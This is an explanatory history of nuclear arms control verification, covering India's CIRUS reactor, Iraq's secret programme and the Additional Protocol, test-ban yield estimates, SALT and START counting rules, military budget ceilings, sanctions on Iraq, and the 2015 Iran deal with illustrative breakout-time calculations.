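Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for international inspection. The reactor, later named CIRUS, had a heat output of 40 megawatts. A reactor of this kind makes roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so in a year of running 70% of the time it would make

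40 × 365 × 0.7 × 1 g ≈ 10 kg,

a little more than one significant quantity. India built its own plant to extract the plutonium, and on 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert.

The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise. This was less far-fetched than it sounds, because American and Soviet engineers in the 1950s and 1960s had also studied using nuclear explosives to dig canals and stimulate gas wells. Canada rejected the argument and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Measuring the plutonium more accurately would not have helped, since the dispute was over what India could do with plutonium it openly possessed. India had not signed the NPT, so it had never agreed to put all its material under safeguards.

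The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1978 published common guidelines with a "trigger list" of reactors, materials and equipment that its members would export only under IAEA safeguards. This made it harder to repeat what India had done with CIRUS, but safeguards on an imported reactor cover only that reactor and its material. India, Pakistan and Israel still have safeguards agreements of this limited type. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the IAEA found everything under safeguards in the three countries had remained in peaceful use that year. All three have nuclear weapons, which they make from material outside the safeguards.

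### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in place. In routine inspections they went only to agreed points in declared facilities, so they did not search the other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment.

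After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq built up a secret enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. Its main method used large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and foreign intelligence agencies were not looking for it. The consultants of 1946 had warned that inspectors would miss unfamiliar new technology, but the process that IAEA inspectors missed in Iraq was older than the agency.

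Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors the power to search wherever they wanted. That June, a team photographed lorries carrying the magnet equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Later searches also uncovered work on centrifuges and bomb design.

Iraq had also planned to use its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, which held roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors came only about twice a year, so Iraq could hope to finish much of the work before the next inspection. Allied bombing stopped the project in January 1991.

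Iraq's secrecy worked, but by then its enrichment plants had made less than 2 kg of slightly enriched uranium, far short of a bomb. Fissile material was still the bottleneck. The accounts were accurate but failed because they covered only the material Iraq had declared. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, traditional safeguards could detect only one of several ways a state might get nuclear weapons, the diversion of declared material.

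### Looking for undeclared sites

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to find out whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency already had evidence that a small sample could reveal a false declaration. In 1992 its analysts had examined samples from North Korea's reprocessing plant and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

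Some of the programme's measures needed no new legal authority. Inspectors could wipe surfaces inside declared plants with cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, where a mass spectrometer can measure the isotopes in trillionths of a gram of uranium. If an operator declares that a plant enriches uranium to 4% and a speck of dust from the plant turns out to be enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain the difference. The test can reveal activity at the plant that is missing from the accounts, but it cannot show how much uranium the plant made.

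Other measures required states' consent, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see any building there with as little as two hours' notice. They can take wipe samples during visits. The state may hide commercial secrets from inspectors as long as they can still settle the question they came to resolve.

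The Additional Protocol recovers part of the 1946 idea. The consultants had wanted any nationally owned enrichment plant to be a clear sign of danger. Under the Protocol, a state may own such a plant, but an undeclared centrifuge workshop is a violation even if no uranium has reached it. Inspectors therefore have a chance to find a programme during construction, before there is any nuclear material to measure.

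The protocol is voluntary, and many governments were slow to accept it. By November 2005, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, 106 states had signed it and 69 had brought it into force. Inspectors also cannot search a whole country at random. They need a reason to look in a particular place, which may come from satellite images, export records, published research or intelligence from other governments.

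In 1999 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a state was in peaceful use. To conclude this, it must find no sign of missing material, of secret production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. Statisticians can estimate how large a loss the annual accounts would reveal, but they have no comparable way to calculate the chance that inspectors would have noticed a plant nobody suspected.

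## Ceilings on missile launchers, test yields and military budgets, 1963–2026

The IAEA could send inspectors into states without nuclear weapons, but until the late 1980s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would let the other inspect its missile bases or test sites. The two governments therefore looked for limits they could check from a distance with satellites and seismometers.

### Three inspections or seven

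Seismometers can detect an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, but in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to police a complete test ban by sending teams to the sites of doubtful tremors. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the following year and called inspection a cover for spies.

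A misunderstanding revived negotiations over how many inspections a nuclear test ban would allow each year. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally, without an interpreter, to a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says the Soviets came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, while Dean maintained that the figure had been eight to ten. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the supposed offer. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, but the Soviet limit was still three. An April newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, says the American and British ambassadors proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

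The difference between three inspections and seven mattered. If five of a year's 50 doubtful tremors were secret tests, inspectors who picked three tremors at random would have a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site, and with seven they would have a 55% chance. Better seismic data would help them choose which tremors to inspect. Soviet and American scientists had suggested putting sealed automatic stations inside both countries to collect such data, but Kennedy told Khrushchev that the two or three on offer were far too few.

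In July 1963 Khrushchev would no longer accept any inspections. Ten days after the final talks opened, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union initialled a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout from the three countries' tests. It did not stop weapons development, and in August, before the Senate had voted on the treaty, American officials were preparing higher-yield underground tests.

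### 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each underground test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, word came from Washington that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. According to a negotiator's memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the delegations had expected a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons and left the choice to their leaders.

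Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was most likely chosen from the three American figures because it interfered least with American weapons programmes. Distant seismic stations could have monitored any of the three, so verification does not explain the choice. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic test site.

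The limit did not take effect until 1976, and both sides were free to test larger weapons before then. American prototypes had two to seven times the permitted yield. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied the data needed to certify the next generation of warheads. The cap on tests therefore only weakly limited the weapons in service. According to *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), the United States went on to deploy a 300-kiloton warhead on its MX missile and a 475-kiloton one on Trident II.

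To check the limit, seismologists had to convert the size of a tremor into kilotons, using an equation of this form:

magnitude = *A* + *B* × log₁₀(yield) + correction for the site.

The American values came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it better, so the same explosion looks larger. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

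The official values of *A* and *B* were secret, but 0.75 is a plausible figure for *B*. If the rock at a site adds 0.3 to the magnitude, a legal test of 150 kilotons appears to be

150 × 10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 377 kilotons.

Correcting for only half the difference still gives 238 kilotons. In 1977 the American monitoring service adopted roughly half the correction the data suggested, because its reviewers wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

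The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* took the accusations further, arguing that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow and that most of the suspect tests were in one area of Kazakhstan. But an inadequate correction for that area's rock would produce the same pattern, and the Alaskan explosion predates the treaty by nine years. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attribute the false claims of cheating to geology.

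The Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. About as many American tests would have appeared to exceed it if measured the same way. Van der Vink directed the study, so his later article with Paine is not independent support for it. But statisticians at Livermore, which had no institutional reason to favour a test ban, also concluded that the Soviets were observing the limit.

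Officials often described the remaining error as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Critics saw this range as room to cheat. If the error was random, though, a 200-kiloton test had only about a one-in-five chance of measuring 150 or below, and the chance that three such tests would all do so was less than 1%.

The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX, in which a shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. At a joint trial in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140. The treaty was ratified in December 1990 with provisions for both methods.

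### Counting silos

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. The first agreement limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads, partly because launchers were easier to see by satellite, according to *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a paper for Congress. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which take months to build and cannot move, and shipyards where submarines were under construction. They could not detect a spare missile stored in a factory or count the warheads under a nose cone.

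The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze launchers for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings:

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |

A country had to retire an older launcher for each new tube above the starting level, so the combined totals stayed at 1,710 and 2,358. The agreement let both sides modernise their missiles and left out bombers, in which the United States was well ahead.

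The Americans were also ahead in fitting missiles with several warheads, each of which could fly to its own target. Engineers call these multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The agreement did not limit them. The effect is plain in the annual figures compiled by Norris and Cochran (1990), in *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, from which these totals for land- and submarine-based missiles come:

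| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
| 1978 | 1,710 | 7,264 | 2,400 | 4,948 |

The last Soviet launcher figure is above the ceiling because the table includes old submarines that the agreement did not count. In the six years after the signing, American missile warheads rose by 80% with no new launchers, and Soviet warheads more than doubled. The Pentagon's published estimates, which also include bomber weapons, rose from 5,700 to 9,200 for the United States and from 2,500 to 5,000 for the Soviet Union between mid-1972 and January 1979.

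The ceiling explains at most part of the American increase. The United States had kept 1,710 launchers since 1967 and deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, before the agreement. The Time essay *A New Approach to Arms Control* points out that the agreed American totals matched the force the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks. The ceiling may have influenced Soviet choices more, since the Soviet Union had been adding silos quickly and deployed its first MIRVs after the agreement.

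MIRVs also undermined the stability that equal numbers of launchers might have brought. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. An attacker that fired all its missiles would destroy only 500 of the enemy's and have none left. With the same number of launchers but ten warheads on each missile, it could aim two warheads at every silo by firing 200 missiles and would have 800 left.

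### From launchers to warheads

In November 1974 the two governments agreed on a framework for a second treaty that would limit MIRVed missiles separately. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed each side 2,250 launchers and bombers, including no more than 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles. Neither side could see inside the other's silos, so the negotiators relied on flight tests, which radar could observe. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but in 1985 the United States took a missile submarine out of service to stay within the limit.

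Lowenthal showed what would happen if negotiators used the same evidence to cap warheads. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads on each, but had tested the missile with seven. The real total was 1,650, and the total under a maximum-tested rule was

550 × 7 = 3,850.

President Reagan had proposed a ceiling of 5,000 warheads for each side's missile force. The maximum-tested rule would have counted every Minuteman III as carrying seven warheads, so those missiles alone would have used up three-quarters of the ceiling. It would also have given the United States a reason to put seven warheads on each one. The alternative was to let inspectors count the warheads, but Lowenthal doubted that either government would accept this.

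In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of ground-launched missiles and to allow inspections at bases and factories. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 then limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, such as three for the Minuteman III. Inspectors could choose a missile and check that it carried no more than that number. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces and on missile flights.

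START's limit of 6,000 warheads was still an accounting figure. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry many bombs. The rules also counted launchers that were no longer weapons. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a US State Department paper, lists empty silos whose missiles the United States had retired and 96 submarine tubes that it had converted to other uses.

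New START, in force from February 2011, came closer to counting the actual number of deployed warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), its limit of 1,550 covered the warheads actually on deployed missiles. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened it, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design while the inspectors counted them. Each bomber still counted as one warhead, because bombers did not normally have nuclear weapons on board and an inspector would usually have found none.

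A few inspections were enough to make large-scale cheating risky. If a country with 400 missiles secretly added one warhead to 80 of them, it would exceed the limit by about 5%. Inspectors who checked ten missiles at random in a year, the most the treaty allowed at bases with deployed weapons, would have an 89% chance of finding at least one violation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States made 16 inspections of all kinds and Russia made 17 in the treaty's first 11 months. They also exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

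### Limits on money

Under a ceiling on launchers, a government can still spend more on bombers or better warheads. Diplomats kept returning to the idea of a ceiling on military spending because it would cover every weapon at once.

The League of Nations did the first serious work on limiting military budgets. Its experts drew up a standard form for reporting military spending before the World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. They intended to compare each country only with its own past spending, because pay, prices and conscription varied too much between countries. The United States preferred to limit weapons directly, and the conference collapsed without a treaty. Germany walked out in 1933 and soon began paying arms manufacturers with bills drawn on a shell company. By 1938 these "Mefo bills" totaled about 12 billion reichsmarks, none of which appeared in the published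 military budget.

In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly endorsed the proposal, but the five never carried it out. At the time, the Soviet Union published a defence budget of about 18 billion roubles a year, with almost no detail. Western governments had good reason to distrust that figure. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev put the true figure at 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the published budget for that year.

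Abraham Becker, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government, studied proposals to limit military budgets in *Military Expenditure Limitation for Arms Control* (1977). Governments would have to agree on whether pensions, border troops and space research were military. They would then need common prices and a way to check each government's own accounts.

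The problem of prices has no neat solution. Suppose country A has 1 million soldiers and buys 4,000 tanks a year, while country B has 2 million soldiers and buys 2,000 tanks. A pays each soldier $10,000, and B pays each soldier 1,000 roubles. A tank costs $1 million in A and 1 million roubles in B.

| | A's forces | B's forces | B compared with A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At A's prices | $14 billion | $22 billion | 57% more |
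| At B's prices | 5 billion roubles | 4 billion roubles | 20% less |

Both comparisons are correct, so each country can show that the other spends more. Estimates of prices can also be badly wrong. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%. It did so because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more roubles than it had thought, not because it had found additional forces.

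Comparing a country with its own past, as the League's experts proposed, avoids the problem of exchange rates. Japan adopted a limit of this kind on its own in November 1976, when the cabinet decided to hold defence spending to 1% of gross national product for the time being. The Japanese parliament and press could read the budget, so no foreign inspector had to check the figure. The government abandoned the formal ceiling in 1987 but kept spending close to 1% for more than three decades afterwards.

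Japan's ceiling limited defence spending as a share of national output and did little to hold down capability. As the economy grew, the annual defence budget rose from about 1.5 trillion yen in 1976 to 3.5 trillion in 1987, when it first slightly exceeded 1% of GNP. Japan also gained room under the ceiling by leaving out military pensions, which NATO members include. The limit lasted because Japanese voters were wary of rearmament and American forces protected the country. In 2022 the government decided to aim for 2% because it had come to see China and North Korea as more dangerous.

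### Scoring verification

In April 2026 researchers at a workshop organised by Uppsala University tried to measure how strictly arms agreements provide for checking. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how deep inspectors' access goes (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them (1.5)
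- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- provisions for satellites and other national monitoring

They gave the last two less weight because they saw them as supporting arrangements rather than direct checks on weapons, but they did not state the figures.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---:|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
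| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk weapons. That gap is modest compared with the differences within each group. Biological weapons can kill huge numbers of people, but the convention that bans them has no inspectors. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored above the high-risk average.

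Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to politics, since the United States and the Soviet Union had equal incentives to demand strict checks and equal power to insist on them. They add that agreements among many states produce weaker verification. The Iran deal fits this account poorly. It had seven state parties and put nearly all the inspection burden on one of them, yet it ranked fourth.

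The ranking also depends on the weights. Suppose one treaty earns 90 for mechanisms and access and 30 for everything else, while another earns 40 and 65. If the two unstated weights are 1.0, the first treaty scores higher, by 57 to 54. With equal weights, the second scores higher, by 57 to 50. Wan and colleagues sensibly built a tool that lets readers change the weights, but whatever the weights, the score leaves out how closely the limited quantity tracks the danger. START outranks New START, although New START's count of missile warheads was more accurate.

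A score based on a treaty's provisions also doesn't show whether anyone is using them. The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and data exchanges stopped. The treaty expired without a successor in February 2026, almost six years after inspectors had last visited the missile bases. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, note that its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

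## Import controls on Iraq and enrichment limits on Iran, 1991–2026

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their limits as equals. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council dictated what the country could buy. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

### Two forms for every shipment

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and ruled that a trade embargo would stay in force until it did. IAEA inspectors handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. They also had to monitor what Iraq bought, because a fermenter that makes animal feed can also grow anthrax, and a machine tool that cuts pump parts can also cut parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium.

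The Council approved a system for tracking such goods in March 1996, described in the United Nations press release *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). When a foreign company planned to sell Iraq a listed item, the company's government notified a joint UNSCOM–IAEA office in New York before shipment, giving the supplier, the goods, the end user and the expected date. Iraq filed its own form for the same purchase through an office in Baghdad. Inspectors could then visit the end user and look for the goods. If only one of the two forms arrived, they had reason to suspect that someone was concealing the purchase.

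The system set a reporting threshold, and the Council meant it to continue after the embargo ended. Germany's delegate said it would have its full effect only then. Until the embargo ended in 2003, a sanctions committee of Council members also had to approve each sale. Later in 1996, United Nations inspectors described the import controls as the final layer of their monitoring and warned that small but significant quantities of banned items were still unaccounted for.

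UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and no weapons inspectors returned until November 2002. During that time nobody could check where an imported pump had gone, so the committee could only approve, refuse or delay a sale. MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* notes that any Council member could delay a contract indefinitely. By early 2002 members, chiefly the United States, were holding up about $5 billion of contracts, many for water, electricity and oil equipment.

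That May the Council adopted a Goods Review List, a 332-page catalogue of civilian items with possible military uses. UN officials had ten days to check each contract. Experts from the IAEA and UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, then compared it with the list, and only listed items went to the committee. In December the Council added items at the request of the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised*. The list sped up ordinary trade, but its drafters had to guess which goods Iraq would want for weapons.

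### The aluminium tubes

Iraq tried to buy more than 100,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, each 81 mm across and 900 mm long, and foreign authorities seized a shipment in June 2001. UN rules controlled tubes of this kind because they could serve as centrifuge rotors. Albright (2003) recalls that President George W. Bush and senior officials described them as centrifuge parts and proof that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

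American analysts had disagreed about the tubes before the war. In the Office of Intelligence's *Iraq* (2002), specialists at the US Energy Department correctly judged that Iraq probably wanted them for conventional weapons, but wrongly thought other signs pointed to a nuclear revival. The IAEA gave a more accurate assessment in March 2003, when its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably for rockets.

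After the invasion that month, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. Its 2004 report, *Nuclear*, concluded that an 81-mm artillery rocket, copied from an Italian design, best explained the tubes. The tubes' specifications had seemed too tight for a rocket. Iraqi drawings from the 1990s allowed the mass of a finished tube to vary by 100 or 150 grams, but in 2000 a committee cut the allowance to 30 grams because the rockets were landing too far apart. The unusual shipping instructions came from an engineer who had studied why earlier tubes corroded when workers stacked them outdoors.

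The rocket explanation has gaps. In the last months before the war, Iraq made its own cruder tubes and accepted them for the same rocket, which suggests that it never needed the expensive ones. Much of the evidence also came from former officials who had reason to deny nuclear work. But the investigators found no design for a centrifuge with an 81-mm aluminium rotor, and the head of the pre-1991 centrifuge programme said that nobody in Iraq could have redesigned the machine to use one. The investigators attributed Iraq's persistence in seeking the expensive tubes to bureaucratic momentum, which is plausible in a government where engineers were afraid to relax a specification.

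The embargo also banned rocket parts, so officials were right to stop the shipment whatever the tubes were for. The intended use mattered only once governments cited the purchase as evidence of a bomb programme.

### A programme that had already ended

The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it had declined since. It found no attempt to buy uranium abroad after that year. When a Ugandan businessman offered some in 2001, Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turned him down and explained that Iraq was under sanctions. Two scientists had kept documents and equipment from the enrichment programme, and senior officials assumed that Saddam would restart the nuclear programme once sanctions ended.

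Import controls were only part of what stopped Iraq's nuclear programme. Bombing in 1991 wrecked most of the nuclear plants, and inspectors demolished others. Iraq also evaded the controls. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Finance and Procurement*, it earned about $11 billion outside UN supervision between the early 1990s and 2003, some $7.5 billion of it through trade agreements with neighbouring governments. It spent part of the money on conventional arms and dual-use goods, using front companies and false cargo descriptions. Iraq was able to smuggle in missile components, so it could probably have smuggled in some centrifuge components too.

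The embargo therefore seems to have worked as much through the threat that it would continue as through the shortages it caused. Saddam wanted above all to end it, and he would have lost his chance of doing so if anyone had found a new enrichment plant. An enrichment programme would also have needed thousands of machines and tons of uranium, which are much harder to hide than a crate of missile parts.

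People outside Iraq could see the leaks in the sanctions more easily than the lack of a nuclear programme. The seized tubes and the trail of front companies were evidence of the leaks, but Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 and could not prove it. Iraq's foreign minister added to the impression of failure in August 2001 by claiming on television that the sanctions effort had collapsed. The United States then went to war over weapons programmes that Iraq had not rebuilt. In 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, reported that Iraq's capacity to make banned weapons had shrunk under sanctions, contradicting nearly everything senior American officials had said before the war (Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. was ‘almost all wrong’ on Iraq threat, report says*).

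### What Iraqi civilians paid

The Iraq Survey Group estimates that Iraq's output per person fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995, and that inflation made most people's savings worthless. The embargo on oil exports caused much of this damage, as did wartime bombing and debts from the war with Iran. Saddam also rejected a UN offer in 1991 to let Iraq sell oil for food and medicine, and accepted a similar scheme only in 1996. By 2003 the scheme had brought in $31 billion of goods, according to the group.

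Incomes clearly collapsed, but the number of deaths is much less certain. A UNICEF survey published in 1999 reported that child mortality in the areas under Saddam's control had more than doubled, from 56 deaths per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Campaigners used it to argue that sanctions had killed half a million children. Surveys after 2003 found no comparable rise, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the earlier data. Several later surveys agree with one another and none depended on that government, so the case for manipulation is strong and the half-million figure is unreliable.

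Most of the hardship came from cutting off Iraq's oil income, and the controls on dual-use equipment added to it by delaying repairs. The UN never tried the equipment controls without the wider embargo, so nobody knows whether they would have been enough to restrain Saddam.

### A year's warning from Iran

Iran built its own enrichment industry, and by 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges. American officials estimated its breakout time at two to three months. This is the time a state needs to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, and it leaves out the work of building the weapon. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, who wanted to lengthen that time to at least a year. The main limits on uranium were these:

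- For ten years Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type, all at Natanz.
- For 15 years it could not enrich above 3.67%, a level suitable for power-reactor fuel.
- For 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use.
- For 15 years it could not enrich at Fordow, a plant under a mountain.

Iran also removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium.

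The target can be checked with the formula for separative work, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU). Let a plant turn a mass *F* of feed into a mass *P* of product and a mass *W* of waste, with uranium-235 fractions *f*, *p* and *w*. Then

*F* = *P* × (*p* − *w*) / (*f* − *w*), *W* = *F* − *P*,

SWU = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*),

where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)].

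One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Suppose the plant starts from natural uranium (*f* = 0.711%) and leaves 0.3% in its waste, known as tails. It then needs

*F* = 28 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,111 kg

of natural uranium and discards 6,083 kg. The values of *V* are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is

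28 × 1.758 + 6,083 × 5.771 − 6,111 × 4.869 ≈ 5,400 SWU.

An IR-1 does about 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. Dividing 5,400 by 4,550 gives 1.19 years, or a little over 14 months.

Iran could start with its permitted stock instead of natural uranium. The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that would take about 530 SWU and yield 7.6 kg of the required 28 kg. Making the other 20.4 kg from natural uranium would take about 3,930 SWU. The total of 4,460 SWU would take the centrifuges 11.7 months, almost exactly the negotiators' target.

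A real breakout might take longer than calculated, because IR-1 centrifuges break down often and engineers would need time to rearrange them for higher enrichment. It could also be faster if the operator left 0.4% uranium-235 in the waste, which would use two more tons of natural uranium but cut the work from 5,400 to about 4,770 SWU.

A larger or more enriched stock shortens the time much more. The next table gives the amounts for one significant quantity, again assuming 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste.

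| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,111 kg | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 745 kg | 1,930 SWU | 5 months |
| 20% | 127 kg | 520 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 127 SWU | 10 days |

Almost two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 3.67% uranium-235, and nearly 98% by the time it reaches 60%. The early stages take the most work because the centrifuges have to process tons of uranium that is almost all uranium-238. This is why the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges.

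A cap on the number of centrifuges also had to specify their type, because better centrifuges shorten the time. Iran's IR-6 may do about 5 SWU a year. If Iran had replaced all 5,060 IR-1s with IR-6s and kept the full permitted stock, it could have made the 28 kg in about nine weeks.

### Compliance, withdrawal and the 60% stock

The limits took effect in January 2016, after Iran had shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia. Inspectors had instruments continuously monitoring the enrichment plant and could track uranium from the mine and centrifuge rotors from the workshop. For the next three years, the IAEA reported each quarter that Iran was within its limits on centrifuges, enrichment and uranium stocks. Iran twice slightly exceeded a separate 130-ton limit on heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, and exported the surplus.

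President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. He objected to the deal's expiry dates and its failure to cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Iran kept to the uranium limits for 14 more months while European governments tried, without much success, to preserve its trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stock and on enrichment. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November, reached 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60% in April, after sabotage at Natanz. Successive IAEA estimates show how the 60% stock grew:

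| Date | Uranium at up to 60% | Divided by 42 kg |
|---|---:|---:|
| November 2021 | 17.7 kg | 0.4 |
| October 2022 | 62.3 kg | 1.5 |
| October 2023 | 128.3 kg | 3.1 |
| October 2024 | 182.3 kg | 4.3 |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 9.7 |
| June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 10.5 |

The last column is roughly the number of bombs Iran could have made if it had enriched the material further and built the weapons. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022, so the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made.

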